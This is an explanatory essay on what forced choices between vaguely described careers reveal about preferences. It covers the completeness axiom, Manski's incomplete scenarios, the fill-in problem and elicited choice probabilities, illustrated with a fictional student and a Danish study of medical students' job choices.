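# Choosing between two careers: what a forced choice between vaguely described options reveals about preferences

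## What a choice between two careers can show

A forced choice is a question that accepts only "the first" or "the second" as an answer. Economists, psychologists and survey researchers ask such questions to learn what people prefer. The answers can mislead them, because people rely on guesses about what the options involve and sometimes have no preference. Even so, researchers often assume that people prefer whichever option they pick.

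Take Ana, who is nineteen. A survey asks her "lawyer or musician?" and she must name one. She says "lawyer".

When Ana chooses lawyer over musician, she may be ranking two gambles, one on how a legal career would turn out and one on how a musical career would, rather than two particular lives. Each option is incompletely specified, meaning that its description leaves out features that matter to the person choosing. The word "lawyer" covers both a partner in a large commercial firm and a solicitor who handles wills in a market town, and "musician" covers an even wider range.

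Ana may instead have been predicting which career she will end up in. Her parents will pay for law school but not for a conservatoire, and she expects to end up in law whichever career she prefers. She could then sincerely answer "lawyer" while wanting the musical life more. The real decision is also two years away, and she expects to learn a good deal before then (economists call this resolvable uncertainty), so even an accurate prediction may differ from what she would pick today.

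### Preference, choice, indifference and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of two things by how much she wants them. Ana can prefer that her local team win on Saturday, although she has no say in the result. The philosopher Hausman (2023) defends a view of this kind in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, where a preference is a person's own comparison of two things, considering everything she cares about. So liking the hours better in music is only one part of a preference between careers.

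A choice is the act of picking, which does not require a preference. For example, Ana can choose one of two identical tins of soup without preferring it to the other.

Indifference means valuing two options exactly equally, so that any improvement to one settles the choice. This is much stricter than what "I don't mind" means. For example, if Ana is indifferent between two ten-euro notes and someone lays a one-cent coin on the left-hand one, she should take the note with the coin.

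Utility is a number that represents how much a person wants something, with higher numbers for things she prefers. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. When outcomes depend on chance, the gaps between the numbers matter too, and we can determine them by asking how she compares options with gambles. Suppose Ana assigns 100 to a permanent seat in an orchestra and 20 to a life of occasional gigs and unwanted teaching. These two end points are arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer. If she finds a small-town legal practice exactly as good as a coin toss between those two musical lives, its utility is 60, halfway between theirs.

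Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here are some invented figures for Ana, with only two ways for each career to go:

| How the career turns out | Utility to Ana | Her estimate of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Law: a small practice in a town she likes | 60 | 50% |
| Law: a large firm and seventy-hour weeks | 30 | 50% |
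| Music: a permanent orchestra seat | 100 | 20% |
| Music: occasional gigs and unwanted teaching | 20 | 80% |

The expected utility of law is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45. For music it is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36. On these figures, Ana is right to say "lawyer", even though the outcome she wants most of the four is an orchestra seat. If she came to believe that her chance of getting one was 40 per cent, the figure for music would rise to 52 and her answer would change, although she would want the same things as before. The switch comes at a little over 31 per cent. An interviewer who heard "lawyer" one year and "musician" the next might wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed.

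### The completeness axiom

The coin-toss comparison gave the small practice its value of 60, but it works only if Ana can make the comparison. She might be unable to say that the practice is better, that the coin toss is better, or that they are equally good. Standard decision theory excludes this possibility with the completeness axiom, which is the assumption that for any two options x and y, a person finds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both. If both hold, she is indifferent, and if only one holds, she prefers one option to the other. If neither holds, her preferences are incomplete and violate the axiom.

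John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form in 1944, were cautious about this assumption. In a passage quoted at length in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017), they asked readers to accept only "for the moment" that a person has "a clear intuition of preference" between any two events. They conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two things they prefer nor call them equally desirable. They thought that how often this happens was a question of fact that deserved further study.

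In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann built a theory parallel to theirs that doesn't assume completeness. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, in a passage quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Aumann thought that all the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but that most are at least attractive as ideals. He found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal, because he could not see why rationality should require anyone to have a definite ranking of every pair of lotteries. Lederman's own examples of hard comparisons include choosing between a job with a better location and one with a better style of work, which is close to Ana's case.

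The usual defence of the axiom is that Ana will end up doing something, and a theory that leaves gaps in her ranking doesn't explain what she does when she reaches one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, take this defence seriously but also accept that people often lack good reasons either way. They give each person two rankings. One contains the comparisons she could defend to any reasonable listener, given her own goals, and may have gaps. The other contains the choices nobody could convince her were wrong, and is complete because she has to act.

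Ana's figures show how the two rankings can differ. In the model of Gilboa and colleagues, gaps in the defensible ranking come from beliefs, because a person may consider a set of probabilities reasonable and have no way to narrow it down. Suppose Ana can say only that her chance of an orchestra seat is between 10 and 50 per cent. The expected utility of music is then between 28 and 60, while law stays at 45. She can defend "law is at least as good" only if law does at least as well at every probability in the range, and it doesn't. Music fails the same test, so her defensible ranking contains neither comparison. In the model, she forms the complete ranking by comparing the lowest expected utility of each option, 45 for law and 28 for music, so she says "lawyer". The interviewer would record the same answer from someone who had wanted to practise law since childhood.

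Which of the two rankings we call a "preference" is partly a matter of definition. But if a survey is meant to find out what Ana wants, it matters a lot whether she compared the options and would stand behind the result, or couldn't compare them and used a rule to choose anyway.

### Why one answer cannot refute completeness

We can't learn from Ana's single answer whether the axiom is true of her. If she says "lawyer", her answer fits a complete ranking with law above music, but also one in which the two are tied and she picked at random. The same holds, with the careers swapped, if she says "musician", and the survey allows no other answer. Asking her once therefore can't show that her preferences are incomplete.

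Gilboa and colleagues make this point in a footnote, but add that the axiom still has some content because it implicitly requires people to make the same choices under the same conditions. Testing it therefore takes at least two answers. Suppose Ana takes the survey again on Thursday and answers "musician", having learned nothing new since Monday. A defender of completeness can still reply that she is indifferent or that she made a mistake.

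To make the axiom testable, Cailloux and Destercke tighten the definition of preference. On their version, a person prefers one option to another only if she feels drawn to it and stays drawn to it over a reasonable stretch of time and through irrelevant changes of context. Completeness then means that people's choices don't shift for irrelevant reasons. As evidence that choices do shift, Cailloux and Destercke cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed in 1969 that people faced repeatedly with the same pair often choose differently on different occasions, with no sign that their tastes have changed. They admit that this may not be enough to refute completeness, since one could describe such people as having complete preferences plus some random error.

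Cailloux and Destercke put more weight on shifts that go predictably in one direction, which random error doesn't explain. One of their examples is a 1988 experiment by Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean the whole beach for $750,000 a year, and another would clean part of it for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between the programmes, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. In a matching task, another 170 people saw both programmes with one figure missing and supplied the figure that would make the two equally good. The experimenters inferred from each figure which programme the person preferred, and only 12 per cent favoured the full clean-up.

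If the two groups were alike, at least a third of people would favour the full clean-up when choosing and fail to favour it when matching. No single stable ranking can explain that, but these people may still have had a sound ranking and either given too much weight to pollution when they chose or handled the numbers badly when they matched. Cailloux and Destercke count the shift as incompleteness because they define preferences as stable, so a reader who rejects that definition need not accept their conclusion. Still, the result makes it hard to treat Ana's one-word answer as a fixed fact about her, since she might have given the other answer if the question had been constructed differently.

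### Psychological and revealed preference

Much of this disagreement comes from using "preference" to mean two different things. The economist Michael Mandler distinguishes them in several works, including *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) and, most recently, the introduction to *Economics without Preferences* (2025). A psychological preference is a person's judgement about which option would be better for her. A revealed preference is defined by her choices, so whatever she picks counts as what she prefers.

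Psychological preference can be incomplete, because Ana may try to judge whether law or music would be better for her and reach no verdict. If someone forces her to choose, she will still have a revealed preference, because by convention the career she names counts as the one she prefers. Her revealed preference is complete because the question requires an answer, so it would be complete even if she had thought little about either career or had tossed a coin.

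Mandler argues that the difference shows up in behaviour. Suppose Ana cannot rank the two careers and keeps what she has unless she is offered something she judges better. She would decline to swap a place at law school for one at a conservatoire, and she would also decline the reverse swap. By the revealed-preference convention, she prefers law to music in the first case and music to law in the second. An economist might combine the two cases and call her indifferent, but she doesn't judge the careers equally good. She keeps what she has because she can't rank them. Mandler thinks her rule is sensible, because a person who freely swaps options she can't rank may, after several swaps, end up with something she judges worse than what she started with. On his view, self-interest requires a person's judgements to be transitive (if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c) but not complete.

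Mandler also doubts that indifference is common enough to explain the hesitation people show. In his example, a couple, Jamie and Pat, are picking a film, and each says "you choose, I'm indifferent". In the textbook theory of consumers, exact indifference is rare. If each possible combination of two goods is a point on a sheet of paper, the combinations exactly as good as a given one form a thin line, and almost every point lies off it. Yet people like Jamie and Pat are common. Mandler concludes that most of them are unable to rank the films and are misdescribing their state. The geometric argument depends on goods that come in continuously varying amounts, which films and careers don't obviously do, and Jamie may just be polite. Still, if Ana says she is "indifferent" between law and music, that is weak evidence that she values them equally. The usual check is to improve one of them slightly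 and see whether she then prefers it.

Economists had good reasons to define preference by choice, because choices are observable and have consequences that private judgements lack. Hausman nevertheless calls revealed preference theory completely untenable, though critics including Erik Angner and Francesco Guala have disputed parts of Hausman's account. In psychology, *Choices without preferences* (2025) describes the completeness axiom as neither compelling as a norm nor plausible as psychology, and analyses how a rational person decides when her preferences are incomplete. Ana's survey answer is conclusive evidence of a revealed preference, because it is one by definition, but only partial evidence of a psychological preference.

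Suppose Ana says "lawyer" only after a long pause. *Incompleteness*, a chapter of the book *The Mind under the Axioms*, separates gaps in a ranking that come from features of the options from gaps that come from what the person doesn't know, and relates this distinction to the one between tastes and beliefs. A somewhat finer division suits Ana's case. She may be unsure about the world, because she doesn't know what either career would bring her. She may be unsure about her tastes, because she doesn't know how much she would value a life in court or on stage even if she knew all its details. She may not yet have worked out what her beliefs and tastes imply. Or she may neither prefer one career to the other nor be indifferent between them.

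## What happens when a career is only partly described

The word "lawyer" leaves out the salary, the hours, the town and the colleagues. Ana will know most of these by the time she accepts a job, but she knows hardly any when an interviewer asks "lawyer or musician?". *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios*, by the economist Charles Manski (1999), examines what her answer can reveal about her preferences when she lacks this information.

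When Ana takes the survey, she lacks some of the information she will have when she decides, and she knows that some of it could change her decision. To answer now, she has to guess what she will find out. Her answer therefore depends on those guesses as well as on what she wants. Manski concludes that such questions elicit preferences mixed with expectations about future events.

Once someone has chosen, it is hard to separate their preferences from their expectations, because different combinations of the two can produce the same choice. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, shows this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that they care about fairness. But suppose the sum is $12, and a purely selfish player thinks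 an offer of $4 has an even chance of being accepted and an offer of $6 is certain to be accepted. Offering $4 would earn him $8 half the time, or $4 on average, so he does better by offering $6 and keeping $6. Manski works through six types of player, combining two sets of preferences (selfish and fair) with three sets of expectations, and four of them offer half.

The answer "musician" is just as ambiguous. One student might give it because she loves music and expects to struggle, and another because she likes music only moderately but overrates her chance of an orchestra seat. A researcher who misjudges a student's expectations will also misjudge her preferences. In Manski's example from education, economists assume that young people consider their own ability when they estimate what more schooling would earn them. If young people don't do this, the economists may wrongly conclude from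 their choices that young people don't care about the returns to schooling.

### How much an ideal respondent could tell us

Manski imagined ideal respondents, who realise that their behaviour may depend on information they don't yet have, and who answer coherently and honestly with what they do have. He wanted to find the most that a researcher could learn from such answers.

We can't learn very much from a forced choice between partly described careers about what people will actually choose. Suppose 100 ideal respondents each name the career they think they are more likely to choose, and 70 of them say "lawyer". Each of those 70 may put her chance of choosing law anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent, and each of the other 30 anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. We should then expect between 35 and 85 of them to choose law. In Manski's words, stated choices in incomplete scenarios are "point predictions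 of uncertain actual choices", meaning that each person gives a single best guess and leaves out how sure she is.

Manski's remedy is to ask people how likely they would be to choose each option. In *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, Blass, Lach and Manski (2008) applied this method to preferences for reliable electricity in Israel. In *Capturing preferences under incomplete scenarios using elicited choice probabilities*, Herriges, Bhattacharjee and Kling (2011) compared it with the usual forced choice.

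Even a carefully stated chance predicts behaviour only if people's expectations about their own choices are right on average and their eventual choices don't depend too strongly on the same events. Suppose 1,000 students each put their chance of choosing law at 60 per cent. If each decision depends on the student's own circumstances, about 600 will choose law. If every decision depends on whether the government cuts legal aid, the number could be 1,000 or zero, even if 60 per cent was a reasonable estimate. People can also be wrong about what they are likely to learn. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023) includes this possibility in its model as a reason why stated and actual choices differ.

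The *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* published two commentaries directly after Manski's 1999 paper. In *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"*, the psychologist Elke Weber (1999) argues that real decisions have so much context that any scenario a researcher writes will be incomplete. If she is right, replacing "lawyer" with a full page about a particular job would reduce Ana's uncertainty but not remove it. Weber sees Manski's contribution as the attempt to combine assumptions about how respondents form preferences with assumptions about what they expect the missing details to be. She also notes that some economists object to all hypothetical questions and trust only predictions based on actual choices.

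In a commentary with the same title, the economist Kenneth Wolpin (1999) cites an attempt to use expectations data in a model of career choices, and his own work with Mark Rosenzweig on surveys that ask mothers whether they wanted their children. Rosenzweig and Wolpin were concerned that mothers may rationalise after the event, so that their answers reflect what has happened since as well as what they wanted beforehand. Similarly, we couldn't safely check Ana's answer by asking her at thirty whether she had always wanted to be a lawyer, because she might adjust her account to justify the career she had by then.

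### What Ana can find out before she decides

In two years, Ana will know only some of what she doesn't know today. Pedersen, Mørkbak and Scarpa distinguish between resolvable and unresolvable uncertainty in *Handling resolvable uncertainty from incomplete scenarios in future doctors' job choice*. Resolvable uncertainty is what people expect to disappear as they collect more information before the real decision. Ana can meet her future colleagues and ask about the hours before she signs a contract. Unresolvable uncertainty will still be there when she decides. Neither she nor anyone else can find out beforehand whether the legal industry will be thriving in twenty years.

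The two kinds of uncertainty affect her answer differently, as the figures from the earlier example show. Law had an expected utility of 45 and music 36, with a 20 per cent chance of an orchestra seat (worth 100) and otherwise occasional gigs (worth 20). Now suppose that a conservatoire teacher will hear her play before she has to decide. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the teacher will be impressed, in which case she would raise her chance of a seat to 50 per cent. Otherwise she would lower it to 10 per cent. (These average out at 20 per cent, so she is being consistent.)

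| What the teacher thinks | Chance | Law | Music | Law minus music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressed | 25% | 45 | 60 | −15 |
| Not impressed | 75% | 45 | 28 | +17 |

So Ana should put her chance of choosing law at 75 per cent. The teacher's opinion is resolvable, and it is why she can't yet be sure what she will choose. She still won't know after the audition whether she will win a seat, so that uncertainty enters the table only through the averages of 60 and 28.

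If there were no audition and nothing else to learn, law would lead by 9 points and Ana could say she was 100 per cent certain to choose it. She would still have no idea whether she would end up with the small practice or the seventy-hour weeks. So we can't infer much about a person's confidence in how a choice will turn out from her confidence about what she will choose.

### A model of the missing details

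Méango and Girsberger (2025), in *Just Ask Them Twice*, turn Manski's argument into a model with two dates, the day of the survey and the day of the decision. A person chooses between job 0 and job 1. On the day of the decision, the return to job 1 over job 0 is S, and she takes job 1 if S is at least zero. On the day of the survey, she doesn't know S because the question has left things out, so the most she can report is a chance:

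P = Pr( S(x, η\*) ≥ 0 | η )

The vertical bar means "given", and η is the Greek letter eta. The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the job example below |
|---|---|---|
| x | What the question states | The wage in each job |
| η | What she knows on the day of the survey and the researcher doesn't | How much she cares about pay, and what she expects the jobs to be like |
| η\* | What she will know on the day of the decision | The same, plus what the jobs are actually like |
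| S | The return to job 1 over job 0, in money | The rise in job 0's wage that would make the two jobs equally good |
| P | Her stated chance of choosing job 1 | Her answer, from 0 to 100 per cent |

In older studies of stated choice, researchers assumed that the respondent already knew S. If she did, P could only be 0 or 100 per cent, and a forced choice would lose no information.

Méango and Girsberger illustrate the model with a choice between a public-sector job (job 0) and a private-sector job (job 1). Each job has an income y and an amenity a, which stands for everything else about working in that sector. The person's utility from a job is

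U = ( α y^β + (1 − α) a^β )^(1/β)

Here α is the weight she puts on income, and β measures how easily income can make up for a worse amenity. When β is 1, each extra unit of income makes up for the same loss of amenity however much of either she has. At lower values, it takes more and more money to compensate for working conditions that are already bad. The interviewer tells her both wages and neither amenity. To find S, we ask what addition to the public wage would give her the same utility in both jobs, and the answer is

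S = ( y₁^β + ((1 − α)/α)(a₁^β − a₀^β) )^(1/β) − y₀

If she weighs income and amenities equally (α = 0.5) and β is 1, S is the difference in wages plus the difference in amenities. Suppose the public job pays €2,000 a month and the private job €2,300. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that conditions in the private job are worse by an amount worth €200 a month to her, and a 30 per cent chance that they are worse by €500. S is then either +€100 or −€200, so she should put her chance of choosing the private job at 70 per cent. A researcher who overlooked amenities would see someone with a 30 per cent chance of turning down an extra €300 a month, and might conclude that she doesn't care much about money.

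S depends on the gap between the two amenities, so Méango and Girsberger include her beliefs about how the amenities in the two sectors move together. If she thinks good conditions in one sector usually go with good conditions in the other, she will expect a fairly stable gap and can be more confident about her choice, even if she is very unsure what either job is like.

### Forecasting a choice and making one

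Ana can give two different answers to the career question without changing her mind about anything. Let S now be how much better law is than music for her, measured in units of utility instead of money. (The chance that S is at least zero is the same either way, but expected utility theory requires averaging utilities.) Suppose Ana believes that, once she knows the details, law will be better than music by 1 unit with probability 0.6 and worse by 4 units with probability 0.4. Perhaps she would find legal work slightly more comfortable, unless the only firms hiring are ones she would hate.

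If we ask which career she expects to choose in two years, she should say law. She will know by then which case she is in, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it is the one where law is better.

If we ask her to commit today, she should say music. The expected advantage of law is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1, so choosing law would risk a large loss for a likely small gain. Her forecast depends only on how likely law is to come out ahead, but a binding choice also depends on how much she could gain or lose. At these odds, her forecast and her choice differ whenever the possible loss is greater than 1.5 units.

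So Ana's answer of "lawyer" could be an honest forecast even though law has the lower expected utility today. Scarpa, Bazzani and colleagues (2020) make the same point about shoppers choosing between olive oils in *Resolvable and near-epistemic uncertainty in stated preference for olive oil*. When the description is incomplete, a shopper who names one oil means that she is more likely to choose it. Unless she is completely certain of her choice, that oil may not give her more utility than the other once she has the missing information.

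The gap between the two answers also shows why Ana might want to wait. If she can put off the decision, she will take law when it is better by 1 and music otherwise. Compared with committing to music today, this gives her an extra unit with probability 0.6, so waiting is worth 0.6 units on average. By making her choose now, the interviewer takes that option away, at least hypothetically.

Much applied work rules out this kind of conflict by assumption. Researchers usually give the resolvable uncertainty about each option a standard mathematical form, which makes the uncertainty about the difference between two options symmetrical. The average of S is then also its midpoint, so a person who is more likely than not to choose law must also expect law to be better on average. Méango (2025), in *Is the Distribution of Resolvable Uncertainty Type I Extreme Value?*, tested the standard form on four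 sets of survey data and rejected it in all four. This alone doesn't show that people's uncertainty is lopsided the way Ana's is.

Which answer we should want depends on how we will use it. Méango and Girsberger want to predict how people respond to policies, and they point out that people will act on the S they actually find, so the average may be irrelevant to a policymaker. A university planning how many law places to offer should ask for forecasts for the same reason. But a friend helping Ana decide whether to sign a binding contract this afternoon needs to know about the possible loss of 4.

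An interviewer can ask for a forecast ("Which do you expect to choose in two years?") or a binding choice ("If you had to commit yourself today, which would you take?"). "Lawyer or musician?" could mean either, so two students with identical tastes and beliefs might give opposite answers because they interpreted the question differently.

### The fill-in problem

If we tell Ana more, such as a salary, she will use it to guess at everything we still haven't told her. This is a problem if we want to change the salary and see how her answer changes.

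Suppose we first describe a legal career with an ordinary salary. As before, law is worth 45 to Ana, with even chances of the small practice (60) and seventy-hour weeks (30). Then we double the salary, which adds 10 to the value of either kind of legal career for her. But she also reasons that junior lawyers who are paid that much usually work long hours, so she raises her estimate of the chance of seventy-hour weeks to 90 per cent. Law is now worth 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40 = 43 to her, down from 45.

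Doubling the salary made law less attractive to Ana, because the money added 10 points but her new belief about the hours took away 12. If music were worth 44 to her, the raise would switch her answer from "lawyer" to "musician". A researcher who assumed that only the salary had changed would wrongly conclude that Ana slightly dislikes money.

Respondents infer a job's unstated features from the stated ones, so changing the description also changes their beliefs. Economists call this the fill-in problem. Most researchers assume that the stated features, W, affect only S, so that a person's chance of choosing a job is Pr(S ≥ 0 | η) in Méango's notation. If she also uses W as evidence about the unstated features, the chance is Pr(S ≥ 0 | W, η). When W changes, we then can't tell from the answers alone how much of the change in her choices comes from preferences and how much from beliefs.

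Researchers often try to prevent this with explicit or implicit instructions to consider only the stated changes and hold everything else equal. These instructions are probably not enough. They don't specify the level at which to hold the hours, so Ana still has to guess. She also knows which salaries tend to go with which hours, and she can't easily ignore that when an interviewer asks her to.

The closest experimental test comes from political science. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten other features, including its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. They asked what these had been like ten years earlier, so that respondents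 would be less likely to think of them as effects of democracy. When the description gave no further details, the two groups' answers differed on all ten features, each time in the direction the researchers had predicted from real democracies.

Dafoe and colleagues also told some participants that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news. The groups' beliefs still diverged in much the same way. Telling people to hold all else equal is a different instruction from telling them to think abstractly, so this result doesn't prove that it would fail. But both require people to set aside what they know about how features go together, and there was little sign that people could do this on request.

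Stating more of the missing details worked better, but only in part. When the description mentioned alliances and trade, the groups' beliefs about these and closely related features moved closer together, but their beliefs about religion or oil reserves did not. Similarly, if we state the hours as well as the salary, Ana no longer has to guess the hours, but she may still draw conclusions about the town, the clients and her chance of promotion. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that a description which fixes too many features starts to sound implausible. Ana would probably suspect a hidden drawback in a junior post that offered a huge salary, short hours and complete security.

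Their most successful approach was to give respondents a reason to think the feature had come about by chance. One of their experiments, with the political scientist Audrey Latura, tested whether people would be more willing to accept a demanding promotion if their employer subsidised childcare. People who read about the subsidy also viewed the employer differently in other respects, perhaps because they took it to be a family-friendly firm. In another version, the firm gave out a limited number of free childcare places by lottery, and respondents learned whether they had won. This reduced the differences in background beliefs but didn't remove them. The researchers suggest that, because the description didn't mention the odds, winners may have assumed there were many places and losers that there were few.

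We could do the same with Ana's salary by telling her that a law firm draws lots to decide which new recruits receive a bonus. If she believed us, she would infer nothing about the hours from winning. It is much harder to see how a lottery could help with the original question. Long training, difficult clients and a fairly steady income are part of what most people mean by "lawyer", so we can't ask Ana to consider the career and assume that she will infer nothing about the life that comes with it.

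## Asking people how likely they are to choose each job

Suppose the interviewer asks Ana for a percentage instead of a career, and she puts her chance of choosing law at 75 per cent. We learn more from this than from "lawyer", but we still don't know what she likes about law or how much she would give up to have it. To find out, economists describe pairs of jobs that differ in known ways, ask people how likely they would be to choose each, and see how the answers change with the descriptions. Blass and colleagues developed the standard way to analyse such answers in their study of electricity supply in Israel, and others have since used it to study what people want from a job.

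### Turning percentages into salaries

We first turn each percentage into odds. If a student gives job B a 75 per cent chance and job A a 25 per cent chance, her odds of choosing B are 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log odds, is about 1.10. Log odds are zero at 50 per cent, positive above it and negative below it.

Blass and colleagues assume that the log odds rise or fall in a straight line with the differences between the jobs:

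ln( q / (1 − q) ) = b₁ × (difference in salary) + b₂ × (difference in hours) + …

Here q is the stated chance of choosing job B, each difference is job B's value minus job A's, and each b measures how strongly the corresponding feature affects the answer. The equation holds if utility is a weighted sum of the features and resolvable uncertainty follows a Type I extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like shape. Méango and Girsberger note that economists use this distribution for convenience, and that Blass and colleagues acknowledge this.

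Suppose a student reads identical descriptions of two jobs and says she is 50 per cent likely to choose each. If we raise job B's salary by €10,000 a year, she says she is 70 per cent likely to choose it, an increase of 0.85 in log odds. If we instead keep the salaries equal and let job B offer control over working hours, she says a little over 60 per cent, an increase of 0.42. Control over her hours has half the effect of the raise, so it is worth about €5,000 a year to her.

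The same raise has a smaller effect on someone who is already fairly sure. If the student had started at 90 per cent, an extra €10,000 would have taken her only to about 95. This is because she would turn job B down only if she learned something quite bad about it, and the money often wouldn't make up for that.

We can compare people's values even when some people are more uncertain than others. Suppose another student has the same tastes but is twice as uncertain about the missing details. The raise would add only 0.42 to her log odds and control over hours only 0.21, but the ratio is the same, so we would still estimate that control is worth €5,000 to her.

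Suppose Ana responds to money like the first student, and says 75 per cent for law when both careers come with the same salary. Her log odds of 1.10 are equivalent to about €13,000 a year, so music would have to pay that much more to bring her to 50 per cent. Adding €5,000 to the musician's salary would lower her chance of choosing law to 66 per cent, and adding €10,000 would lower it to 56 per cent. In a forced choice she would say "lawyer" at all three salaries, and we would see no effect of salary.

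The €13,000 covers everything Ana associates with the words "lawyer" and "musician" apart from salary, including her guesses about hours, colleagues and job security as well as how much she would enjoy each kind of work. We can trust the figure only if she doesn't change those guesses when we change the salary, which is the fill-in problem again.

### Answers of 0 and 100 per cent

Some people say they would certainly choose one of the jobs. The log odds of 100 per cent are infinite, and those of 0 per cent are minus infinity, so researchers replace these answers with numbers just inside the range. Pedersen and colleagues, for example, used 0.1 and 99.9 per cent.

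If we then averaged the log odds, our results would depend on which replacement we picked. Suppose five students consider the same pair of jobs and give job B chances of 30, 50, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. If we replace the 100 with 99, their average log odds correspond to a 75 per cent chance. If we replace it with 99.9, they correspond to 83 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 60 per cent in both cases.

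This is why Blass and colleagues use median regression, also known as least absolute deviations. It fits the middle answer for each combination of features, rather than the average that ordinary regression fits. Moving an extreme answer farther from the fitted line doesn't change the fit, as long as the answer stays on the same side. To treat the result as an average taste, we have to assume tastes are spread symmetrically around the middle.

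Median regression also limits the distortion caused by people's tendency to round their answers to the nearest 5 or 10 per cent. Rounding 52 to 50 changes the log odds by only 0.08, but rounding 97 to 100 makes them infinite. In a median regression, a student who rounded 97 to 100 would usually count as well above the line either way.

The method is less good at showing how people differ. To estimate each person's tastes separately, we need more answers from that person than there are features to value, and most surveys don't ask that many questions. In *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities*, Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024) also point out that if some people find the descriptions much less complete than others do, their answers will respond less to every feature, and a median regression that pools everyone can give wrong estimates even in a very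 large sample. Their alternative can estimate how both tastes and uncertainty vary, but it requires an assumption about how tastes are distributed in the population.

### Future doctors in Denmark

Denmark has too few family doctors in rural areas. In October 2015, Pedersen and colleagues asked 316 medical students in the final years of their training to each consider 12 pairs of jobs in rural practices. They recruited the students through internet forums at the four Danish universities that train doctors. The 167 students born on odd dates picked one job from each pair, and the 149 born on even dates moved a slider to show how likely they were to choose each job.

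The descriptions covered seven features:

- the population of the town
- the number of doctors in the practice
- control over working hours
- the distance to school, day care and leisure activities
- the distance to the student's closest family
- job security for a partner
- a yearly bonus of up to 300,000 kroner

They left out workload, on-call duties, administrative work and other details because a focus group had suggested these mattered less. A doctor could ask about all of them before accepting a post, so the students had good reason to be unsure of their choices.

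About 85 per cent of the answers on the slider were strictly between 0 and 100. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the students who gave these answers found the descriptions too incomplete to be certain which job they would choose. They interpret an answer of 0 or 100 as meaning that the student expected to learn nothing that would change her mind.

The students' reports of how certain they felt don't fit this interpretation well. Those who gave only 0 or 100 described themselves as uncertain more often (69 per cent) than those who gave answers strictly between 0 and 100 (57 per cent). We would expect the opposite if the ends of the scale meant certainty. Perhaps some students used the slider as if it were a forced choice and pushed it all the way towards the job they liked better. Others may have been certain which job they would take but uncertain how it would turn out.

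Only 3 per cent of the answers were exactly 50. The students who picked jobs could also say they were indifferent, and did so for 8 per cent of the pairs. Some people who would call themselves indifferent may lean slightly towards one job when they have a scale to show it on. But the slider started at 50 and students had to click on it before they could continue, which may have encouraged them to move it.

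Answers of 50 are hard to interpret in any survey. Pedersen and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin and others, who found that many people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. Such answers were less common when people were shown a numerical scale. Even a carefully considered 50 doesn't necessarily mean that someone values the jobs equally, because a forecast doesn't measure how much better or worse each job might turn out to be.

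To compare the two formats, Pedersen and colleagues fitted a conventional choice model to the choices and a median regression to the percentages. They checked how often each model predicted the job a student favoured, counting anything above 50 per cent as favouring a job. Each model was right for 78 per cent of the answers in the choice group and 75 per cent in the percentage group. The researchers also fitted each model to 85 per cent of the students in its own group and used it to predict the answers of the rest. The choice model was right 79 per cent of the time and the median regression 75 per cent.

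So the percentages were about as useful as the choices for predicting which job students would favour. But the researchers tested these predictions against other survey answers, and didn't find out which jobs the students took. The test also treats a 51 per cent chance the same as a 99 per cent chance, so it ignores most of the information the slider adds. The two models had identical success rates in each group, to the second decimal place. This would happen if both models predicted the same favourite in every pair, in which case the test can't show which format better captures what students want.

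Estimates of how much students value each feature differed quite a lot between question formats and models, and for most features the model made more difference than the format. In the choice group, a high degree of control over working hours was worth about 389,000 kroner a year, more than the largest bonus on offer. The figure fell to 269,000 when the researchers turned the percentages into choices and applied the same kind of model, and to 156,000 when they used median regression. The choice data also suggested that living within cycling distance of family was worth 295,000 kroner compared with a long drive. Median regression gave a negative value, although it wasn't clearly different from zero.

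Other comparisons have the same problem. Herriges and colleagues varied both the response format and the amount of information in a survey about lakes in Iowa, and found that the two formats implied significantly different preferences. But as Kettlewell and colleagues note, Herriges and colleagues also analysed the formats with different models, so it is hard to know whether the response format or the model caused the difference.

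Kettlewell and colleagues avoided this problem in a survey about alternatives to petrol cars in Australia by using the same assumptions about tastes to analyse both formats. The results were broadly similar, but only the percentages showed that people disliked cars that run on liquefied petroleum gas, which fits what has happened in the market since. The percentages also showed more variation in tastes for size and fuel type, perhaps because they reflect small changes that leave a person's favourite the same.

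Simply asking people which job they would choose also has advantages. It is closer to real life, where people usually have to pick a job without estimating how likely they are to choose it. Some respondents may also struggle with probabilities, although Pedersen and colleagues cite studies in which people in rural areas of developing countries understood the basic properties of probability well. Medical students are an easier group to test the method on than the general public.

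### Students in New York

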